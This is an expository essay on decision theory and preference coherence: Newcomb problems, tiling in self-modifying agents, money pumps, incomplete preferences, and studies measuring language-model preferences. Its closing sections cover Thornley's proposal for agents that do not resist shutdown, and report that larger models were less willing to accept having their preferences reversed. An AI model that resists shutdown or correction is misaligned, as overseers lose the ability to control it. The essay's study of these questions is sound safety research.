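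We can use the distinction to answer Gibbard and Harper, who thought the predictor merely rewards irrationality. The predictor gives the million to anyone who takes one box for any reason, including a causal theorist who does so by mistake. If it instead punished causal theorists for their theory, it would leave the box empty even for those who took only one box, and nobody could blame them for ending up poor.

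Gibbard and Harper also described a version in which people see what is in the opaque box before deciding whether to take the other $1,000. They considered it absurd for someone who can see the million to refuse the thousand, and concluded that getting rich doesn't show that a choice is rational. Yudkowsky replied that this judges a new decision procedure by whether its choices look sensible under the old one, and that nobody who used that standard could ever change procedures. He instead uses one's current procedure to calculate how well agents with each procedure fare. This reply defends comparing procedures, but it doesn't give a causal theorist who is already looking at the million a reason to leave the thousand behind, since by her current procedure she would lose $1,000 by refusing it.

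Causal theorists can propose a narrower definition of fairness, under which results depend only on acts the agent has already performed. Yudkowsky agrees that they always do best in problems that fit this definition. He uses Parfit's story of a man stranded in the desert to show that it leaves out too much. A driver will rescue the man only if she expects him to pay her $100 once they reach his home. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs her $20. Once home, the man will have nothing to gain by paying, and she can see in his face that he won't. She is trying to make a profit, not rewarding irrationality. People judge one another this way all the time, so we can't dismiss the problem as a philosopher's trick.

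The story supports Yudkowsky's case against the narrower definition, but it also shows a weakness in his own. Some people blush more than others because of how they reason, and some sincerely believe they will pay and then don't. The results therefore depend partly on how people decide, so the problem isn't strictly fair, as he admits. Gloria's method is guaranteed to do best only in fair problems. For most real encounters, the argument gives a causal theorist reason to want a different procedure but doesn't establish which one.

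His definition also requires results to depend only on decisions the agent definitely faces at some point. Nesov's game breaks this rule, because what Omega pays on heads depends on a decision the agent faces only on tails. So does Newcomb's Revenge, in which the demon asks what you would have done in a different game. One can therefore accept Yudkowsky's account of fair problems and still refuse to pay Omega.

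### Which properties an agent's successors keep

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, ask which agents would leave themselves unchanged. They treat an agent as a series of agents that each make one decision. An earlier agent trusts a later one if, given a certain range of possible modifications, the earlier agent would not prefer to modify the later one. A set of properties "tiles" if every agent that has them trusts the later agents in its series.

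Earlier research on tiling studied agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so such an agent has difficulty trusting a successor that relies on the same kind of proofs. Stuart Armstrong noted that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't prove that those agents tile.

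Causal decision theory fails the test because of Newcomb's Problem. Demski and colleagues try to show that updateless agents pass it. They represent a self-modification as an act that forces the agent to make certain choices in other situations. They assume that every such act has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing, as when a robot pretends to apply a soldering iron to its circuits.

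Their first result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once from its initial probabilities. They assume a policy's value depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. For any policy that includes self-modifications, the agent could get the same value from one that behaves identically without them. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Their fairness assumption is broader than Yudkowsky's because it lets outcomes depend on the whole policy, including choices the agent never has to make, so it covers Nesov's game.

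Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and so never has to trust its later self. A realistic agent has to work out some of its choices when they arise, so its earlier self must be able to trust its later self without knowing what it will choose.

They therefore turn to Dai's first version of updateless choice, in which the agent still uses its initial probabilities but chooses only its response to the present observation. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and before the second press someone erases its memory of the first and tells it that this is the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability r to having pressed red the first time, the expected payoff in dollars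 is 5r for red and 10(1 − r) for green. It therefore presses red whenever r is above two-thirds, even though always pressing green would earn more. Such an agent would have reason to turn itself into one that chooses whole policies.

Demski and colleagues first assume that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent will also judge each of that policy's acts to be at least as good. The agent then has no reason to modify itself. But they call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, because it amounts to assuming that the agent already thinks well of its own decisions.

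Their third theorem comes closer to the result they want. The agent knows that it will follow its decision procedure later, but not which act the procedure will select. Under a more detailed fairness assumption, an act that forces a particular later choice is worth the same as an outwardly identical act that forces nothing, given that the agent will make the same choice anyway. The agent also expects its procedure to do at least as well as any choice it could force now, so it gains nothing by forcing one.

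The proof needs strong assumptions. Each modification can change only one choice, and it can't force further modifications. The agent's choices must not create coordination problems like the one with the buttons. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* proposes a weaker condition, which allows the estimate to be too low as long as the shortfall averages out to zero as the agent learns.

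Limited computing power creates another problem. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, which may be almost arbitrary if it has not had time to think. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to use what it later works out unless it has a reason not to. Their example is a version of Nesov's game with smaller stakes and a biased coin, in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. Omega shows the agent several practice tosses before the one that counts.

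If Omega's payment depends only on what the agent would do after the practice tosses it saw, the agent's best policy is to estimate the bias from those tosses and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, and every bias was equally likely at the start, the agent should ignore the evidence and pay. So the best updateless policy uses evidence to the extent that Omega does. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to get the same behaviour from an agent whose uncertainty comes from unfinished calculations.

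They present their theorems as preliminary sketches. *Understanding Trust Project Update* describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. Abram Demski has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory, according to his profile at MATS, a research mentoring programme. He now studies trust between reasoners that have limited computing power and do update on what they learn. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one reasoner and AI progress as another, and asks when one should trust the other.

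## A self-modifying agent whose preferences are incoherent

The chess program that would not reset itself evaluated each possible rewrite with the utility function it already had. An agent whose preferences fit no utility function cannot do this. Omohundro argued in 2007 that such an agent will waste resources and, if it can rewrite itself, will repair its preferences until they fit a utility function. Yudkowsky argues the point about waste in more detail in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). If Omohundro is also right about the repair, Yudkowsky's claim about agents with a constant utility function matters for more agents than it seems to, because agents that start without a utility function will tend to acquire one.

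### Paying to end up where one started

Suppose a diner prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A waiter is about to give her a mushroom slice, and she pays a penny to have pineapple instead. She then accepts a free swap from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom. She now has the slice she started with and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because she would have done strictly better by refusing every offer. In Omohundro's version, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

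The diner can avoid this particular loss by looking ahead. She knows that she would swap an onion slice for mushroom, so she keeps the pineapple. She has paid a penny for a slice she likes better than the first one.

But the waiter can exploit her with a different series of offers. He first offers an onion slice for a penny. If she declines, he offers a free pineapple slice, and if she declines that too, she can choose between onion and mushroom for free. She would take the mushroom at that last choice. Because she prefers pineapple to mushroom, she would accept the pineapple before getting that far. And because she would rather pay a penny for onion than have pineapple for free, she pays at the start. She could have had the onion slice for free by declining twice and then choosing it, but her own later preferences prevented this, as they did for the sophisticated chooser who bought a lock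 for his switch.

Inconsistent rates of exchange have the same effect. Yudkowsky's Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 1 orange and only 5 apples. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If the administrator rejects a cheap way of saving a life and pays for an expensive one, he could save more people by moving the money. His choices must therefore fit some price per life, except when a purchase is too large for the remaining budget. He may never have thought of such a price, and several may fit equally well.

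### Preferences with gaps

Yudkowsky describes these results as part of a large family of "coherence theorems" that all point towards expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that people worried about AI had misread these theorems. He argued that no theorem proves their claim that an agent must either act as if it maximized expected utility or be liable to follow dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, and it isn't about losses. Dutch book theorems are about losses, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent can rank its options. Money pumps can support the axioms, but only with further assumptions that one may reject.

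One reader answered with a short theorem. If an agent has a price for moving from any situation to any other, and nobody can pump it for money, then its preferences don't form a cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. It also assumes that the agent can compare any two situations, since the agent has a price for every move, and this was the assumption Thornley doubted most. By the end, the two agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

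That assumption is the completeness axiom. Given any two options, a complete agent either prefers one or is indifferent, and if it is indifferent, any improvement to one option makes it prefer that option. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives an example in which this fails. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though he prefers mint with chips to plain mint. No utility function can represent these preferences or those of Broome's Abraham.

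A money pump threatens him as well. He has mint with chips, and someone offers to swap it for pistachio. He has no preference against the pistachio, so he may accept. He is then offered plain mint for the pistachio, and again he may accept. If he makes both swaps, he ends up with a flavour he likes less than the one he started with. Unlike the diner, he doesn't have to make either swap. Thornley suggests that such an agent never take an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once he has given up mint with chips, he must keep the pistachio when offered plain mint.

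The rule never forces a far-sighted agent to act against its preferences, provided that they are transitive. Suppose it forbade an option X, because the agent had turned down a better option A, and left only an option Y that the agent liked even less than X. Since the agent prefers A to X and X to Y, by transitivity it would also prefer A to Y. An agent that knew what was coming would have seen this and kept A. (An agent that didn't know may lose something by following its preferences, but that could be due to its ignorance and not to the gaps.)

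Abraham could follow this rule too. When he sets out for the mountain, he turns down the option of refusing at once, which he prefers to turning back later. Thornley's rule therefore forbids him to turn back, and he has to kill his son. This violates none of his preferences, since he has none between killing Isaac and turning back, but it is disturbing that Isaac's life depends on an option that no longer exists. Gustafsson would say that this happens because the rule lets the past affect a choice. Thornley replies that it hardly matters whether the rule is rational in this sense, because he wants to know what artificial agents could do, and they could certainly make a plan and stick to it.

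### What any behaviour could be maximizing

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection, that every possible pattern of behaviour maximizes some utility function, so we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximizes expected utility. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates his point with a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. Its behaviour maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever twitch it actually makes in each situation and 0 to anything else. The diner may likewise value a history in which she eats a mushroom slice after handling two others. People who pay to fly to Paris and back aren't being money-pumped, because they wanted the trip.

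This objection extends the problem raised by Machina's example of the mother and her fair coin. If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, any choices can fit some utility function, and the first condition of the proof that planning and acting agree becomes trivial to meet.

One reply is that we must specify what the utilities are about before looking at the behaviour. The AI researcher John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* does this by supposing that an agent cares only about the state of the world at a certain final time, and that the present state and the agent's act determine the next state. Suppose the agent can reach any state from any other but always stays where it is. Staying is best only if no other state is better. Since this holds wherever the agent starts, all the states must be equally good. More generally, if an agent sometimes ends up in X when it could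 have reached Y, and sometimes in Y when it could have reached X, its behaviour is best only if X and Y have the same value. If such ties connect all the final states, the behaviour is best only if the agent doesn't care which one it ends up in.

Nobody in this world offers trades or tries to exploit anyone, so the theorem avoids the complaint that real agents rarely meet money pumps. It barely constrains agents that care about what happens along the way, because any behaviour is optimal again if the intermediate steps can be rewarded freely enough. Wentworth thinks this is right, because an agent needs consistent preferences about distant results only if it is trying to affect them. He also acknowledges that the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about the present state.

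But the theorem doesn't answer Thornley. Suppose the man with the ice cream receives a single offer and keeps what he has unless he prefers the flavour on offer. He won't trade pistachio for either kind of mint, or either kind of mint for pistachio. By Wentworth's reasoning, the only utility function that fits this behaviour gives all three flavours the same value. Yet he never ends up with a flavour he likes less than one he could have had. The theorem shows that he isn't maximizing a utility function over flavours, but not that he loses anything. A critic in the comments made the related objection that the theorem starts by assigning values to outcomes, whereas a coherence theorem should derive them from preferences.

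Grace replies to Shah in another way. She thinks what goes on inside the creature matters, not only whether an observer could find a utility function that fits its behavior. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy just to sit there together, while the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second is likely to move once its couple settles the argument. Similarly, an assistant program might agree to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrade to one with morning classes at $7, and then give up the morning classes to save a dollar. It could have wanted exactly this sequence. But if it wants only a good membership and more money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

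### How much a capable agent would gain from consistency

Even if incoherent preferences can lead to losses, a capable agent may not find it worthwhile to remove them. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines the argument that AI systems as capable as people will avoid exploitation and will therefore act as if they maximized expected utility. Bales rejects all the argument's premises in their original form, though he thinks something weaker still holds.

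Bales begins with the axioms. Nobody has found a money pump for continuity, the axiom about tiny changes in probabilities. Suppose an agent would pay the same penny to avoid a risk of some disaster whether the risk were 10%, 0.01% or any smaller number. This may be extravagant, but the agent isn't certain to lose anything, since it might have suffered the disaster if it hadn't paid. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work for his purpose of predicting behaviour, but he doesn't argue the point against Thornley.

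He then doubts that capable agents will remove every weakness that a money pump could exploit. Company boards face ruthless competition, yet many decide by majority vote, and majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X even if each member's preferences are consistent. To exploit such preferences, someone has to know about them, want to exploit them, and have the right things to trade. An exploiter can also use fraud, threats or better information, which work even on agents with consistent preferences. An agent that spends effort making its preferences consistent can't spend that effort on understanding the stock market. Checking a very detailed set of preferences for consistency may also take more computation than any real machine could manage.

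Wentworth would object that we face choices all the time, whether or not anyone is out to exploit us. The taxi rides waste time even if the drivers are honest. Bales accepts that ordinary events can lead an agent round in a circle, but thinks this gives it a reason to be consistent only about the choices it is likely to face. He concludes that the threat of exploitation will probably push AI systems towards expected utility, most strongly in common situations and in those where someone might really take advantage of them, but that it may not push them very far.

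Bales thinks Shah's objection is also a reason to make a weaker claim. We can't predict anything from the fact that a system maximizes expected utility unless we know roughly what kind of utility function it has, and that knowledge may be more useful than the theory.

### Who decides that the repair is an improvement

Grace lists three ways the advantages of coherence could change an agent. The agent may reform itself, its makers or a selection process may favour coherent designs, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Omohundro's argument about self-modification relies on the first, which is the hardest to justify.

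The agent has to judge any repair to its preferences by the same preferences that need repairing. Any of the six possible rankings of her three toppings would stop the diner from paying for swaps that return her to the topping she started with. Three of these rankings each reverse only one of her current preferences.

| New ranking, best first | Preference it reverses | What her repaired self would do |
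|---|---|---|
| Onion, pineapple, mushroom | Mushroom over onion | Pay to swap mushroom for onion |
| Pineapple, mushroom, onion | Onion over pineapple | Pay to swap onion for pineapple |
| Mushroom, onion, pineapple | Pineapple over mushroom | Pay to swap pineapple for mushroom |

The diner now regards every trade in the last column as paying for something worse. Bales makes this point about an AI system that designs its successor. If the system has circular preferences and the successor doesn't, the successor will sometimes spend resources to bring about results that the original system considers worse. The other three rankings each reverse two of the diner's preferences, so they seem even less attractive.

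She does have one preference outside the circle, which is to keep her penny. That gives her a reason to stop paying for nothing, but it doesn't determine which topping she should rank first, or require her to rank them at all. *Closest stable alternative preferences*, by Stuart Armstrong, mentions an "unlosing" agent, which keeps a record of its past decisions and follows its original preferences unless doing so would complete a losing circle. If the diner followed this policy with the first waiter, she would refuse the last swap and eat the onion slice. If she had started with a different slice, she might have ended up with a different one. Like Thornley's rule, the policy uses a record of past decisions in place of a utility function.

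Grace says it isn't clear to her that a truly incoherent creature should want to reform, by its own standards. Elsewhere, she gives an example. Suppose you are indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. Then $1 is worth the same to you as $2. The same reasoning extends to anything else with a price in dollars, until you are indifferent between nearly everything, and losing a dollar is not clearly a loss. You can then show that it would be better to become more coherent, but also that it would be better to become less coherent. Grace notes that slightly incoherent people don't in fact feel indifferent to everything, and that they seem to become more coherent over time. She guesses that in practice such creatures often do want to reform.

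An agent could break the deadlock by treating some of its preferences as more important than others. The diner might be sure that money matters and care little about toppings. Armstrong calls these attitudes meta-preferences, and says that they determine how the agent will repair itself, rather than its ordinary preferences. None of the axioms supplies them. Omohundro's argument therefore assumes an agent that already cares about consistency, or at least cares more about avoiding losses than about keeping the preferences that cause them.

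Armstrong thinks the pressure on an agent to make its preferences consistent depends on how many related decisions it faces. An agent that makes one decision has no reason to change, but one that makes trillions will lose a great deal if they conflict. An ideal agent could choose its responses to every possible situation at once, so that none conflicted. A real agent can neither foresee everything nor store its whole history, so it may have to compress its past decisions into a simpler rule, such as a utility function. The result depends on whether it is short of memory, computing power or time. Armstrong found that an agent that settles for good enough results could turn into almost anything, and that an agent that roughly maximizes one utility function might come to maximize a different one exactly.

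Grace expects more continuity than this. If a creature will sometimes exchange a red ball for ten blue balls and sometimes for fifteen, she expects it to settle on a rate of about twelve, not to develop an unrelated desire such as riding dolphins. This seems plausible for conflicting exchange rates, which have a natural middle, but the diner's circular preferences don't have one.

The other two routes avoid the problem of self-judgement because someone or something else decides what counts as an improvement. If you refuse to pay $13 for a ball and your AI system then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you have wasted money, and you have a reason to fix the system even if it would not change itself. Grace doesn't know how strong these forces are. Humans have been subject to them for hundreds of thousands of years and still choose inconsistently in the Allais gambles.

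### Measuring the preferences of language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, provide some evidence about the second route. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, such as owning a pet parrot or AI systems gaining property rights. They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, then repeated the question with the order reversed. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some random variation.

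The larger models were more coherent. In the largest, the probability that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%. The larger models also valued gambles closer to the expected utility of their outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

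A model can do well on these tests and still have preferences that conflict over time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums up to 60 months later. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely fitted a hyperbolic curve like the saver's, and hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better. If such a model always measures delays from the present, it will abandon its plans as the saver did. But Mazeika and colleagues didn't give a model the same dated choice at two times, so their results don't show whether it would abandon its plans.

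*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) challenges the assumption that a model has one ranking blurred by noise. The researchers asked seven models to compare 50 items on each of four subjects: jokes, moral dilemmas about a runaway car, city populations, and the half-lives of atoms. Suppose a model has one ranking with the same noise on every item. If it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

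The two results are less opposed than they look. Chawla and colleagues' rule is stricter than a ban on circular preferences. A single ranking can break it if some items are noisier than others, which Mazeika and colleagues' statistical method allows. But such a ranking could not produce a true circle like the one with the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on a different one each time. Its choices can then go in a circle, as majority votes can even when every voter is consistent. By their estimate, Google's Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five for the dilemmas, though their method was less reliable at recovering that many. They attribute the variety to the conflicting values of the people who wrote and rated the training data. But some models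 also needed several rankings for half-lives, which have right answers, and Qwen 2.5 14B needed more than four, so conflicting values can't be the whole explanation. A model may sometimes be guessing in several different ways.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), twelve models chose between investments, each with an expected return and a measure of risk. Their preferences were almost never circular, and all were risk-averse. But the strength of their preferences changed when Buchanan and Foster changed an option's place in the list or added a third option that was plainly worse than one of the others. This rarely changed which investment a model chose, except when it was close to indifferent. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they choose.

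It is also unclear how much these preferences guide what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models consistently ranked outcomes such as saving lives in particular countries. Utilities fitted to some of the models' choices predicted 94.4% of the others. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and similar texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text won. Other models judged the texts without knowing what was at stake. Texts written for a high-ranked outcome beat texts written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to make an effort raised the figure to 76.8%, so they had room to improve. They may have treated the sponsor as fictional, but they did write worse when a fictional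 sponsor would fund something harmful.

None of these experiments let a model rewrite itself. Larger models were more coherent because of how their developers built and trained them, which supports Grace's second route and not Omohundro's claim about self-repair. Developers can also set preferences directly. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and it matched their targets closely. The nearest thing to evidence about self-modification is that Mazeika and colleagues' larger models were less willing to accept futures in which their preferences had been reversed. But this was also a stated choice, and Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that a model may not act on it.

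### Leaving the gaps in on purpose

If incoherent agents always made their preferences coherent, one proposal for keeping AI systems under control could not work. Thornley wants to train agents that don't resist being shut down. This is hard to achieve with complete preferences, because an agent that is indifferent between a short life and a long one will want the long one as soon as the long one gets slightly better. He therefore proposes to give agents preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent might prefer making more paperclips to fewer before a given shutdown date, but no number of paperclips would make it prefer a later date to an earlier one. He proves that, under some further conditions, the agent would maximize expected utility while ignoring its effect on when it gets shut down.

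Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random. Such an agent can follow a single strategy even though its acts vary, like the person who tosses a coin every evening and acts on the result. It can also avoid money pumps without filling the gaps in its preferences, as long as it can make plans and stick to them.

Training is the more immediate threat to the gaps in an agent's preferences. In the environments developers commonly use, at least one optimal policy always makes the same choice in the same state, so an agent trained there may end up with complete preferences. Thornley's method tries to prevent this by giving an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length and by keeping it from remembering which lengths it chose before. He and his co-authors report that this works in simple agents that learn from rewards. But a developer who later trained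 such an agent in the usual way might accidentally fill in its preferences, even if the agent had no reason to do so itself.
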